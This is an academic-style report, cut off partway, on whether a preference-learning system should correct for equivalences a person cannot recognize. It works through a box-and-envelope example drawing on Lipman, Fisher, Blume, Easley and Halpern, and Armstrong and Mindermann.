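# Should a system that learns human preferences correct for equivalences the person could not recognize?

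## The question and a running example

People sometimes value the same thing differently under different descriptions, in some cases because they cannot tell that the descriptions are of the same thing. This creates a problem for a preference learner, a system that infers what a person wants from her choices, ratings or statements in order to act on it. When she chooses differently under two equivalent descriptions, the system has to decide whether to treat the difference as a mistake to correct, a preference to honor, or a sign that she was missing a piece of information.

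### How a preference learner works

The system starts by collecting data on a person's behavior, such as which articles she opened or which of two answers she rated higher. It then fits a function that assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes she wants more, so that the choices in the data are likely under the function. Economists call this a utility function and computer scientists call it a reward function. Finally, the system uses the function to choose for her, often among options she never faced.

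The fitting step needs an assumption about how wants turn into choices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe the usual assumption that people choose the best option, apart from random noise. In their formula, the chance that a person picks an option is proportional to e raised to the power α × (the option's expected utility). At α = 0 the person picks at random, and when α is large the person picks the best option almost every time. The learner uses this formula to infer utilities from choices. They object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, which random noise does not capture. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model might predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

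Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, applies the same idea to sequences of actions. It starts from behavior and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behavior that earns a lot of reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published real-world case they know of, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to work out how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

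The method assumes that people maximize expected reward *given their beliefs* about what their actions lead to, so a driver who avoids a bridge may dislike bridges or may think this one is closed. Rawat and Rust show that many combinations of rewards and beliefs fit the same behavior equally well. Economists often avoid this ambiguity by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption doesn't help when the problem is that the person doesn't know something.

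Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting chatbots to human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that scores answers to match the raters' verdicts. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, and equal scores give even odds. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks about the president of South Africa, and the rater prefers a longer answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to a bare "Jacob Zuma". Newer methods such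 as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model but learn from the same kind of comparison. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats RLHF as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, since both are attempts to infer a hidden reward from people's choices.

The reward model in RLHF scores the text of an answer, and its formula doesn't require two answers with the same content but different wording to get the same score. If raters consistently favor one wording, the fitted scores for that wording will be higher.

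### One thing, two descriptions

Description invariance is the principle that a thing should be valued the same however it is described. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman wrote in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They thought the principle so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

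A framing effect is a change in choice or judgment caused by describing the same options differently. The two psychologists had already shown, in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), that such changes are predictable and occur with real money as well as hypothetical sums. Their 1986 paper reports a study by McNeil and colleagues in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five, and that the figures for radiation are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same statistics as deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Of those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic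 patients.

Tversky and Kahneman held that nothing could justify a shift like this. Other researchers are less sure that framing effects are always faults. People rate ground beef more favorably as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that "lean" may just have nicer associations, or that listeners may take the word as a hint that this beef is leaner than most, in which case they are using real information. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) defends framing effects of this kind at length.

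Two descriptions can also be equivalent for different reasons. "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent. Every patient either survives or dies, so a reader can work out one figure from the other by subtraction alone. "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for the same Roman orator, but that is a historical fact that nobody could work out by reasoning alone.

The Cicero case comes from the philosopher Fisher's *Description invariance* (2023). Her imagined history student admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline, finds many of Tully's legal defenses dull, and so rates Cicero the better orator. Fisher says that the student is not being incoherent and simply doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same man. She also imagines a customer who has just tried on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. The customer would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant called it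 "the Givenchy one". Here ignorance is no excuse, because the customer has already worn the dress and the brand name gives no information about how it fits. Fisher concludes that not knowing that two descriptions match excuses different valuations only if the person thinks they might refer to different things, and only if that difference would be a good reason to value them differently.

Fisher's student needed a history book to learn that Cicero was Tully. To recognize a logical equivalence, a person in a strict sense needs nothing beyond what she already knows, but she may still be unable to work it out. Standard models of knowledge assume logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* entry describes this as the main complaint against those models, because real people have limited powers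 of reasoning. Someone can know the axioms of a mathematical theory and have no idea whether a difficult theorem is true. Subtracting 85 from 100 is easy, but other logical equivalences are entirely out of a person's reach, and for her they are much more like the equivalence of Cicero and Tully. Fisher leaves this case open, remarking in a footnote that her principle may need more work to deal with people who fail to infer everything their beliefs imply.

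### The box and the envelope

This report uses an example throughout, adapted from the economist Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), in which a person cannot recognize an equivalence. Someone offers a woman a closed box and tells her that it holds $0 if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1, so the box holds $200.

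She understands the rule but doesn't know the digit. All ten digits seem equally likely to her, so she gives the box a nine in ten chance of holding the money. She is risk-neutral, meaning she values a gamble at its average payoff, so the box is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 to her.

She now makes two choices. Offered the box or $190 in cash, she takes the cash. Offered the cash or an envelope marked "$200", whose label she trusts, she takes the envelope. Her ranking is envelope, cash, box, which is consistent by itself. But the box and the envelope both hold $200, so she has ranked equal amounts differently, and she gave up $10 by turning down the box.

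Lipman's example uses a sure amount of $100. The version here changes that amount and adds the envelope, the risk neutrality and the even odds on the digits. At $100, this woman's choices would show no reversal, because she would take a box worth $180 to her over the $100 and would take the envelope over it too. Any sure amount between $180 and $200 produces a reversal.

As Lipman points out, the usual economic analysis predicts that a rational person takes the box. She knows the rule, the rule and the definition of a square root together determine what is inside, and the analysis assumes she knows whatever follows from what she knows. Lipman counts cases like hers as framing effects and builds a formal theory of people who miss such implications. He sets aside people who know that two descriptions are equivalent and react differently anyway. That distinction is worth keeping because an unrecognized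 equivalence, where the person does not know that two descriptions are of the same thing, may not be the only source of framing effects.

A computer can easily find the digit. Time's *The Longest Root* reports that researchers in England had computed the square root of 2 to 100,000 digits by 1967. *The square root of 2* (Nemiroff and Bonnell, 1994) provides five million digits in a free file. A preference learner could look up or compute the answer before the woman finished reading the rule.

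### Three readings of her choices

The story so far includes the woman's reasons, but a preference learner can't observe them. It observes only two choices, the cash over the box and the envelope over the cash, and at least three explanations fit them.

- **The error reading:** the box and the envelope are worth the same to her, and she passed over the box through a slip in reasoning or execution.
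- **The preference reading:** she values a box whose contents hang on an obscure digit less than an envelope with the sum written on it, and would go on doing so if she knew that both held $200.
- **The belief reading:** she values money the same way in both choices, and only her beliefs about what the box holds set it apart from the envelope.

People explain each other's choices in much the same ways. Evans and colleagues showed subjects a map on which a walker passes up a nearby donut shop, heads toward a vegetarian cafe, and goes into a second branch of the donut shop just before reaching the cafe. The subjects then wrote down why they thought he had done it. Some thought he did not know about the closer branch. Others thought he might like the second one better, and others that he had meant to go to the cafe but gave in to temptation. Later sections discuss which explanation fits the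 woman with the box, and whether any further choices could settle it.

The engineers' assumptions can rule out one reading before the learner has any evidence. Suppose they assume that she knows what the box holds and cares only about money, with one dollar counting as one unit of utility. The formula above then gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(10α)) that she takes $190 over $200, which is below one half for any α above zero. If she turns down such boxes repeatedly, noise becomes a poor explanation, and the learner will fit her choices better by giving boxes a lower reward. The system can therefore arrive at the error reading or the preference reading, but not the belief reading, because its model does not allow for a person who is unsure about arithmetic.

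### What the system has to decide

Suppose the woman lets the system choose for her, and she is again offered the box or $190. The system has computed the digit and determined that the box holds $200. It could take the cash, as she would, or take the box and bring her $10 more. It could also tell her the digit and let her choose, or first ask whether she wants to know it.

The system must also decide what to record about her values, which will affect choices unrelated to this box. On the error reading, it records that she values money the same however it is offered, and it treats her refusal as noise. On the preference reading, it records a dislike of boxes like this one, strong enough that she ranks $200 in such a box below $190 in cash, and it may steer her away from similar offers for years. On the belief reading, it records that she wants the money and did not know the digit.

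The action a system takes for her does not determine what it records about her. One system might take the box while still recording that she dislikes such boxes, because it estimates that the extra $10 outweighs the dislike. Another might record only that she was missing the digit and still take the $190, because that is what she would have told it to do.

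## What it means that a person could not recognize an equivalence

A person recognizes an equivalence when she knows, at the time she chooses, that two descriptions refer to the same thing. The woman could work out what the box holds with enough time and paper, but she doesn't know it when she has to choose, so she doesn't recognize that the box and the envelope hold the same amount.

We still need to explain when this kind of ignorance excuses a person for valuing one thing in two ways, and how an observer who sees only her choices could tell which equivalences she recognizes.

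### When ignorance is an excuse

Fisher builds up her version of description invariance in five steps, making each change in response to a particular case. She begins with imaginary people who are perfectly rational and know everything. They value a thing the same way whatever anyone calls it, because a name can't tell them anything new about it.

Real people may not know that two descriptions are of the same thing, so version (2) excuses anyone who doesn't, such as the history student who rates Cicero above Tully. That would also excuse the shopper with the Givenchy dress, so version (3) adds that the person must think the descriptions might be of different things, in a way that would justify valuing them differently.

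Version (4) responds to a case in which people rate a basketball player more highly when they read that he made 40% of his shots than when they read that he missed 60%. The two descriptions look equivalent, but some readers may take the figures as minimums. A player who made *at least* 40% might have made half, while a player who missed at least 60% made 40% at best, so anyone who reads the descriptions this way has good reason to rate the first player higher. Fisher therefore changes the principle to concern the descriptions as the person understood them when she made her judgment.

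The evidence that people read the figures this way is mixed. Fisher cites experiments by Mandel that link "at least" readings to framing effects, and two other studies in which such readings could not explain the whole effect. The reflection test is whether a person who has considered both descriptions would call them the same problem. Fisher doubts that this test can settle the matter, because seeing both sentences together may change how people read each one.

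Version (5) allows for information leakage, meaning what a speaker's choice of words reveals. Even if everyone takes 40% to mean exactly 40%, people tend to say "made" of a player who shoots well compared with others, and a listener can reasonably infer that the player does. Fisher adds a second excuse, parallel to the first, instead of deciding whether being better than other players is part of the player's performance or its context. A person may value a thing differently if she thinks its context might differ between the two descriptions, and if that difference would be a good reason to do so.

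The woman with the box seems to qualify for the first excuse. She doesn't know that the box and the envelope hold the same amount. She thinks the box might be empty, and an empty box would be a good reason to prefer the envelope. She could also claim the second excuse if she suspected that anyone who hides a prize behind the 10,000th digit of a square root has probably left the box empty.

But the verdict depends on what "know" means. In the ordinary sense, she doesn't know what is in the box. In standard models of knowledge she is logically omniscient, so she knows the digit and has no excuse. Fisher does not resolve this difference in the footnote. The wording also causes difficulty with people who never think about the question. Someone who reads that 90 of 100 patients survive, and never wonders how this compares with 10 deaths in 100, has no belief that the two might differ. Read literally,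 version (5) does not excuse this reader, although she only missed an inference.

### Reading recognition off preferences

The standard model of knowledge can't describe the woman, because it says that a person knows a statement when it is true in every possible world she hasn't ruled out. The square root of 2 has the same digits in every possible world, so under this model she knows the 10,000th digit.

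Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways to avoid assuming that a person knows everything that follows from what she knows. The first simply lists the statements she knows. The second requires her to be aware of a statement before she can know it. The third gives her an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each question, and she knows whatever gets a "yes". The fourth adds worlds that break the laws of logic, so that she can treat as possible a world in which the digit is 1. In simple settings all four can describe the same states of knowledge, but the paper shows that they differ in other settings, especially when probabilities are involved. The woman gives a one-in-ten chance to the box being empty, and the model has to assign that probability to a world that breaks the laws of logic, because the box isn't empty in any consistent world.

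Lipman takes this last route and uses the person's preferences to decide which impossible worlds to add. He starts from what she would choose after each thing someone might tell her. He defines an information set as a collection of statements that don't contradict one another, and a state of the world as an information set so complete that any further statement would contradict it. S(I) is the set of states in which every statement in the information set I is true. Two information sets I and I′ are logically equivalent when S(I) = S(I′).

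Suppose she maximizes expected utility, with a probability for each state and a utility for each payoff. After learning I, she drops every state outside S(I), rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and picks the option with the highest average utility. Lipman's Proposition 1 is that such a person must have the same preferences after learning either of two logically equivalent pieces of information, I and I′, because her averages depend only on the set of remaining states, and S(I) is the same set as S(I′). So if her preferences shift between equivalent wordings, no choice of probabilities and utilities over the consistent states can describe her.

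Lipman then calls I "recognized equivalent" to I′ if the two are logically equivalent and she has the same preferences over every possible bet on the states after either one. Finally, he adds impossible states until, in the enlarged set, two information sets are true in exactly the same states only when she recognizes them as equivalent.

He gives three reasons for not including every impossible state from the start. First, the model would become unmanageably large. If she can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, it needs at least 100,000 states, only one of which is truly possible, and she has to rank every way of attaching payoffs to them. Second, some of the states would be very strange, such as one in which 200 times 1 is not 200, and would need a justification. Third, the standard theory requires her to have sensible preferences after any information, including being told that envelope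 *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*.

### The box with an impossible state

To fit the example to Lipman's theory, imagine a single box that comes with one of two notes. The rule note gives the rule about the digit, and the plain note reads "This box holds $200." Because the digit is not 1, the rule note is true only if the box holds $200. The only two consistent states are therefore that the box is full and both notes are true, or that it is empty and both are false.

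Each note rules out the empty state, so the notes are logically equivalent, and by Proposition 1 an expected utility maximizer would value the box at $200 after reading either. The woman values it at $180 after the rule note and at $200 after the plain one. Given a choice between the box and $190, she takes the cash after the rule note and the box after the plain one. She doesn't recognize the equivalence, and the model must include a state in which the rule note is true and the plain note is false.

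| State | Rule note | Plain note | Box holds | Probability before any note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | true | true | $200 | 0.45 |
| Empty | false | false | $0 | 0.50 |
| Impossible | true | false | $0 | 0.05 |

The probabilities are invented, except that the full state has to be nine times as likely as the impossible one. After the rule note, she drops the empty state. The remaining probabilities, 0.45 and 0.05, rescale to 0.9 and 0.1, so the box is worth 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $0 = $180. After the plain note, only the full state is left, so the box is worth $200. Both of her choices now maximize expected utility, and a dollar is worth the same to her throughout.

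This construction expresses the belief reading mathematically, but it would give the same result for a woman who knew the digit and just disliked boxes of this kind. Her preferences would also differ between the two notes, so by Lipman's definition she would fail to "recognize" the equivalence, and the same impossible state would account for her choices. Lipman sets such cases aside, but the mathematics does not exclude them.

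The added states are also not unique. Suppose that after the rule note she gives the impossible state a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and that in that state the box holds $100. The box is again worth 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $100 = $180. Lipman places no restriction on what options pay in impossible states, so an observer can't tell from her choices whether she fears a small chance of nothing or a larger chance of half the money. He also admits that it isn't clear whether anyone could observe enough of a person's preferences, one full set for each thing she might learn, to test the theory conclusively.

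The theory doesn't fit everyone, because a suitable set of states exists only if the person's preferences meet a condition that Lipman calls consistency. Consistency requires, among other things, that if she can work out a second fact from a first, and a third from the second, then she can work out the third from the first. This fails for anyone who can do only a fixed amount of reasoning. Suppose she has one hour, and needs an hour of arithmetic to get from the rule to a halfway result and another hour to get from there to the digit. She can work out the halfway result from the rule, and the digit from the halfway result, but not the digit from the rule. The condition also excludes someone who can work out each of two facts from what she has heard, yet would still learn something from hearing the two stated together. Most people reason against some deadline, so these are large exclusions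 for a theory of people with limited reasoning ability.

### Options as pieces of language

Lipman describes an option in the traditional way, by its outcome in each state. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) instead define an option by its wording, as a short program of the form "if *t* then *a*, otherwise *b*", where *t* is a test, meaning a yes-or-no statement about the world. An example is to buy IBM shares if the broker recommends them and Google shares otherwise. The theory derives the states, along with the person's probabilities and utilities, from her preferences over programs, instead of starting with a list of states.

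Which options count as equivalent depends on what the person takes for granted. Blume and colleagues call the statements she takes for granted her theory, written AX. Two options are equivalent relative to AX if they give the same result under every interpretation that makes all of AX true. By their Proposition 5, a person who satisfies a consistency rule must be indifferent between options that her own theory makes equivalent. Roughly, the rule is that if two lists contain the same options, she can't prefer each option on the first list to the one paired with it on the second. She can satisfy this rule and still rank two options differently when they are equivalent only under the observer's theory.

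They apply this to the lung cancer study, in which more people chose radiation when they read about deaths than when they read about survival. In their language, "68 of 100 are alive after a year" and "32 of 100 are dead after a year" are separate tests, and no rule of the language connects them. A person whose axioms include the connection must judge surgery the same way under both descriptions. A person whose axioms lack it can prefer surgery under one description but not the other and still maximize expected utility over her own set of states.

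The box becomes the program "if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1 then $0, otherwise $200", and the envelope becomes "$200". If the woman's axioms include the statement that the digit is not 1, she must value the two equally. If they don't, she is making an ordinary bet on an uncertain event. This version needs no impossible state, because the language treats the statement about the digit as a yes-or-no question with no arithmetic inside it. Blume and colleagues also suggest measuring framing bias from the observer's point of view, as the probability the person gives to states where two statements the observer considers equivalent have different truth values. For the woman, this probability is 10%.

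Failures to recognize purely logical equivalences are harder to model. It is not easy to see that "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" is equivalent to "not ((not *p* and not *r*) or (not *q* and not *r*))", but under ordinary interpretations the person has to treat them as the same whatever her axioms are. Blume and colleagues relax this by allowing interpretations in which a statement and its negation can both be true in a state, or both fail to be true. These are again impossible states, and the main results still hold as long as the person considers only finitely many tests.

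Blume and colleagues take no position on whether lacking an axiom is a fault. Sometimes it clearly isn't, because the observer has the wrong theory. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) consider someone who would rather bet that some water is above 150 degrees than that it is boiling. An observer who thinks in Celsius will conclude that she has missed an implication, but she may be thinking in Fahrenheit. They show that an observer with enough data on her bets can test whether her reasoning is flawed or might only rest on different background assumptions. If different assumptions could explain her bets, the observer can also work out which of his assumptions she shares.

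### Does rationality demand recognition?

"Could not recognize" covers several quite different situations:

- The equivalence is *unnoticed*, and would be obvious if someone pointed it out. Ninety survivors in 100 and ten deaths in 100 are an example.
- The equivalence is *teachable*. She wouldn't get there alone, but she could follow an explanation.
- The equivalence is *derivable only in principle*. It follows from what she knows, but the derivation is too long for her to carry out, as with the box.
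- The equivalence *depends on facts* that she doesn't have and can't reach by reasoning, as with Cicero and Tully.

Expected utility theory separates only the last item on this list from the rest. It treats subtracting 10 from 100 the same way as computing 10,000 digits. Savage, who gave the theory its best-known axioms in 1954, was uneasy about this. In a 1967 passage that Lipman quotes, he notes that the axioms require people to act on all the logical implications of what they know. He asks whether anyone could improve on that, "or would that entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe". Lipman partly answers him by adding states that make it possible to describe, without contradiction, a person who misses implications. This doesn't show how such a person ought to reason.

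Some philosophers, including Smithies (2015) in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, think ideal rationality literally requires certainty in every logical truth and equal confidence in any two logically equivalent statements. Both requirements come from the axioms of probability, and many people treat them as a convenient fiction, as ecologists do when they treat an animal population as a continuous quantity.

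In an example from the philosopher Christensen, Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she doesn't conclude that Kelly is in danger because she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Kelly has reasoned badly, while Cherry only lacks a fact. A person who corrected every mistake like Kelly's would, in the limit, see every logical consequence of her beliefs, but she would still lack facts she hadn't learned, such as where the bears were.

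Smithies considers the objection that people can't be required to do this because nobody can. He replies that people are sometimes irrational in ways they can't help. For example, a patient with Capgras delusion, who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife, may be unable to give up the belief, but it is still irrational. Smithies also separates ideal standards from ordinary ones, which make allowances for human limits. The woman with the box falls short only of the ideal standards. Her digit is a matter of arithmetic, and Smithies argues in detail only for logic, though he thinks the same reasons extend further. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argues that we can treat someone as having beliefs and desires while assuming only an imperfect ability to deduce things. If that is right, a preference learner can attribute stable desires to the woman without assuming that she knows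 the digit.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, thinks that Kelly's case proves much less than Smithies and Christensen suppose. Kelly has good reason to care whether she is in danger, and the conclusion is one easy step from what she knows, but most logical consequences are neither interesting nor easy. Following the philosopher Harman, Dogramaci proposes that rationality requires a person to believe a consequence of what she knows only if she is interested in it, or ought to be, and it is either simple or one she has recognized.

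He adds Hacking's idea that if a person has considered two statements and *can know* that the first is never true without the second, she should be at least as confident of the second as of the first. If she can know this in both directions, she should be equally confident of both. So an equivalence constrains her confidence only when she can know it. Mathematicians who gave different odds to the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma before anyone had proved them equivalent were not irrational.

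The two sides mostly agree about unnoticed equivalences. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One group read that a program would save 200 people for certain, and 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average outcome. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same program, and 78% preferred the gamble. A single subtraction shows that the two descriptions are equivalent, and anyone making the choice has reason to care that they are.

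Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, explain how someone can miss so short a step. In their model, a person considers statements one at a time and accepts each one she is inclined to accept, unless it conflicts with something she has already accepted, in which case she keeps the earlier judgment. She might be inclined to think that saving 200 people for certain is better than the gamble, and also that the gamble is better than letting 400 people die for certain. These inclinations conflict only because "saving 200" and "letting 400 die" describe the same program. If she hasn't noticed that, she can hold both, and the wording of the question determines which one she considers first.

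Teachable equivalences are harder to judge. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin discuss an experiment in which a computer draws a ball that is either red or blue. The subject and two computers each vote for a color, but only the computers can see the ball. The subject wins $2 if the majority is right. The computers always vote red when the ball is red. When it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability and red otherwise. The subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. "My vote decides the outcome" is therefore equivalent to "my vote decides the outcome and the ball is blue", and voting blue can never do worse than voting red. This takes a few sentences to explain, but even after 40 rounds, 80% of subjects were still voting red more than 15% of the time.

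If rationality required people to take every simple step, it would require logical omniscience, because every consequence in elementary logic follows by some series of simple steps. So the simplicity of each step isn't enough to show that these subjects were irrational. Dogramaci avoids requiring omniscience by making a step compulsory only when the person has, or ought to have, an interest in where it leads. This excuses people from drawing idle consequences, but it works less well for someone with money at stake, who arguably ought to take an interest in whatever leads to the answer. He also holds that rationality does not demand calculating more or faster, but he offers this as an intuition, without an argument. It seems clear that the subject's position changes once someone explains that the computers can disagree only over a blue ball. The conclusion is then a single step away, and on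 Dogramaci's view she is required to take it.

The box is well beyond that. The schoolbook method finds each new digit of a square root with a multiplication and a subtraction on numbers about as long as the string of digits already found. Finding ten thousand digits takes roughly 100 million single-digit steps, or more than three years of nonstop work at one step per second. Smithies would still say that the woman falls short of the ideal. On Dogramaci's view, she isn't required to be certain of the digit, because it isn't a simple consequence of what she knows and she has no proof or other evidence of it.

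One of Dogramaci's arguments doesn't help the woman, though. Christensen compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which no human can play but which is the standard for judging every move. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to move, whereas a believer can decline to form an opinion. But the woman, like the chess player, has to choose, either the box or the cash.

That makes it important to say what she should do without the digit, but standard theory offers only the advice to compute it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a starker example. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Computing the digit is almost certainly impossible in practice, and taking the 0.6 seems plainly rational.

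They support this with a theory about long series of decisions. By their definition, a rational agent must not keep expecting more than it gets. It must also never permanently stop testing any efficiently computable strategy whose promised reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects. It may keep rejecting such a strategy only if the total reward in those tests falls further and further short of the total promised. If nobody with the agent's computing power can predict remote digits of π better than chance, a rational agent eventually bets on a digit only when the sure payment is below 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that no theory of this kind can give the right odds for a single bet in advance.

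By this standard the woman's choice looks good. Suppose she faced a long series of boxes like hers, each tied to a different remote digit, and a tenth of those digits were 1s. Choosing the box every time would bring her an average of $1,800 per ten boxes, while taking the cash would bring $1,900. Her policy of taking the cash loses $10 on this box but gains $10 per box on average. The calculation would change if she had a computer that could quickly find the digit, so whether an equivalence is "derivable only in principle" depends on the person's tools and deadline as well as on the person. If a preference learner shows her the digit and she has reason to trust it, she can recognize that the box and envelope are equivalent by rereading the rule.

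Nobody in this debate thinks that rationality requires a person to recognize equivalences that depend on facts. Even Smithies finds it implausible that a rational person must be certain that Hesperus is Phosphorus, two names that ancient astronomers gave to Venus before anyone knew they were the same object. The history student can reason perfectly and still take Cicero and Tully for two men. Fisher treats whether a student of Roman history ought to have looked it up as a separate question about how careful he was, which has no bearing on whether his opinions fit together.

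## Error, preference or missing belief: what choices can reveal

Whether or not the woman with the box should have known the digit, a preference learner has to work out why she chose the cash over the box and the envelope over the cash. An error, a preference or a missing belief could each explain both choices, and the three explanations can be written so that they make identical predictions.

### Three hypotheses, one record

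A hypothesis that predicts a person's choices has to specify her beliefs, her values, and how she uses them to make a decision. This table gives one version of each reading.

| Reading | Beliefs | Utilities | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The box holds $200 | One unit per dollar | Take a tenth off any prize with a condition attached, then pick the higher score, with some noise |
| Preference | The box holds $200 | One unit per dollar, minus 20 for a box that hangs on an obscure digit | Pick the higher expected utility, with some noise |
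| Belief | Nine in ten that the box holds $200, otherwise nothing | One unit per dollar | Pick the higher expected utility, with some noise |

In the error version, she knows the digit but undervalues conditional prizes out of habit, even when she knows the condition is met. In the preference version, she also knows the digit, and having her money in such a box bothers her as much as losing $20 would.

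Under all three hypotheses, the box scores 180, the cash 190 and the envelope 200. Suppose the noise follows the usual formula, with α = 0.2. Each hypothesis then gives her an 88% chance of taking the cash over the box, the same chance of taking the envelope over the cash, and a 78% chance of doing both.

Bayes' rule tells the learner how to update:

P(hypothesis | choices) ∝ P(choices | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

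Suppose the learner starts with probabilities of 20% for error, 20% for preference and 60% for a missing belief. Multiplying each by 0.78 and rescaling so that they sum to 100% gives the same probabilities. They would still be the same if she made the same two choices a thousand times.

Repetition would still count against purely random error, but the learner can't tell a *systematic* slip apart from a dislike or a missing belief.

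Suppose the system knows the digit and has to choose between the box and $190 on her behalf. Under the error and belief readings, it should take the box, which is worth $200 to her. Under the preference reading, it should take the cash, because the box is worth only $180 to her even though it is full. If the system averages over the readings and gives the preference reading probability *q*, the box is worth 200 − 20*q* dollars, which is more than the cash only if *q* is below one half. If two systems have seen the same choices but one started with *q* at 20% and the other at 60%, the first takes the box and the second takes the cash, and seeing more of these choices would never bring them into agreement.

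The error and belief readings lead to the same conclusion about the box but call for different ways of helping her. On the belief reading, telling her the digit would change her mind, while on the error reading she already knows it and needs a reminder to use it.

### Correcting the act and correcting the values

A system might "correct" the woman in two senses. It corrects her *act* when it does something she would not have done, such as taking the box. It corrects her *values* when it attributes to her values other than those her choices suggest at face value. Taken at face value, her choices here suggest that she dislikes such boxes.

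The two corrections call for different evidence. To justify taking the box, the system needs to know the digit and be confident enough that she doesn't strongly dislike the box. It doesn't need to know whether she made a slip or lacked a fact. To justify a new record of her values, it needs a reason to favor one explanation of her choice over the others, and the digit doesn't provide one.

The costs of a mistake also differ, because a wrong act costs her the equivalent of $10 once, while a wrong record keeps costing her. If she only wants money, taking the cash forgoes $10, and if she does dislike the box, taking it leaves her with something worth $180 to her instead of $190. Now suppose the system wrongly records a $20 dislike, and she is later offered fifty more full boxes, each as an alternative to a sum between $180 and $200. The system turns down every box, at an average loss of $10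 each, or $500 in total.

She is also less likely to catch a wrong record than a wrong action. If the system takes the box when she wanted the cash, she can see that and complain, but she may never find out what it has recorded about her.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the learner could not settle the matter even by watching her in many more situations and choosing the simplest explanation of everything she does.

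They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, which says what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, a list of what she would do in every situation. Her beliefs, biases and mistakes all belong to the planner. So the preference reading explains the woman's refusal by her reward function, while the error and belief readings explain it by her planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows a person's whole policy and exactly how her environment works, which is much more than any real system knows. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

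The obvious response is to favor simple pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and find that some absurd pairs do extremely well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behavior regardless.
- In every situation she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- In every situation she wants to avoid doing what she does, and she always fails.

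Each of these absurd pairs takes only a few lines of code on top of the policy itself. No pair that produces her behavior can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. So the absurd pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. We can also reverse both halves of any sensible pair, so that she wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. This produces the same behavior, and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the woman likes money or hates it and is very bad at avoiding it.

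The last step in the argument is a conjecture that a sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and can change when the same person hears the questions in a different order. The conjecture seems plausible to me, given how much detail such an account needs. Even if it is false, the sensible pair only ties with the absurd ones, so simplicity still gives no reason to choose it.

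The result rests on several assumptions. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations are short. They also allow any function to count as a planner and let the learner see only behavior. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not favor the sensible pair.

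### Assumptions that narrow the field

People work out what others want all the time, and often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behavior, and call these *normative assumptions*. Most replies to their result supply assumptions of this kind.

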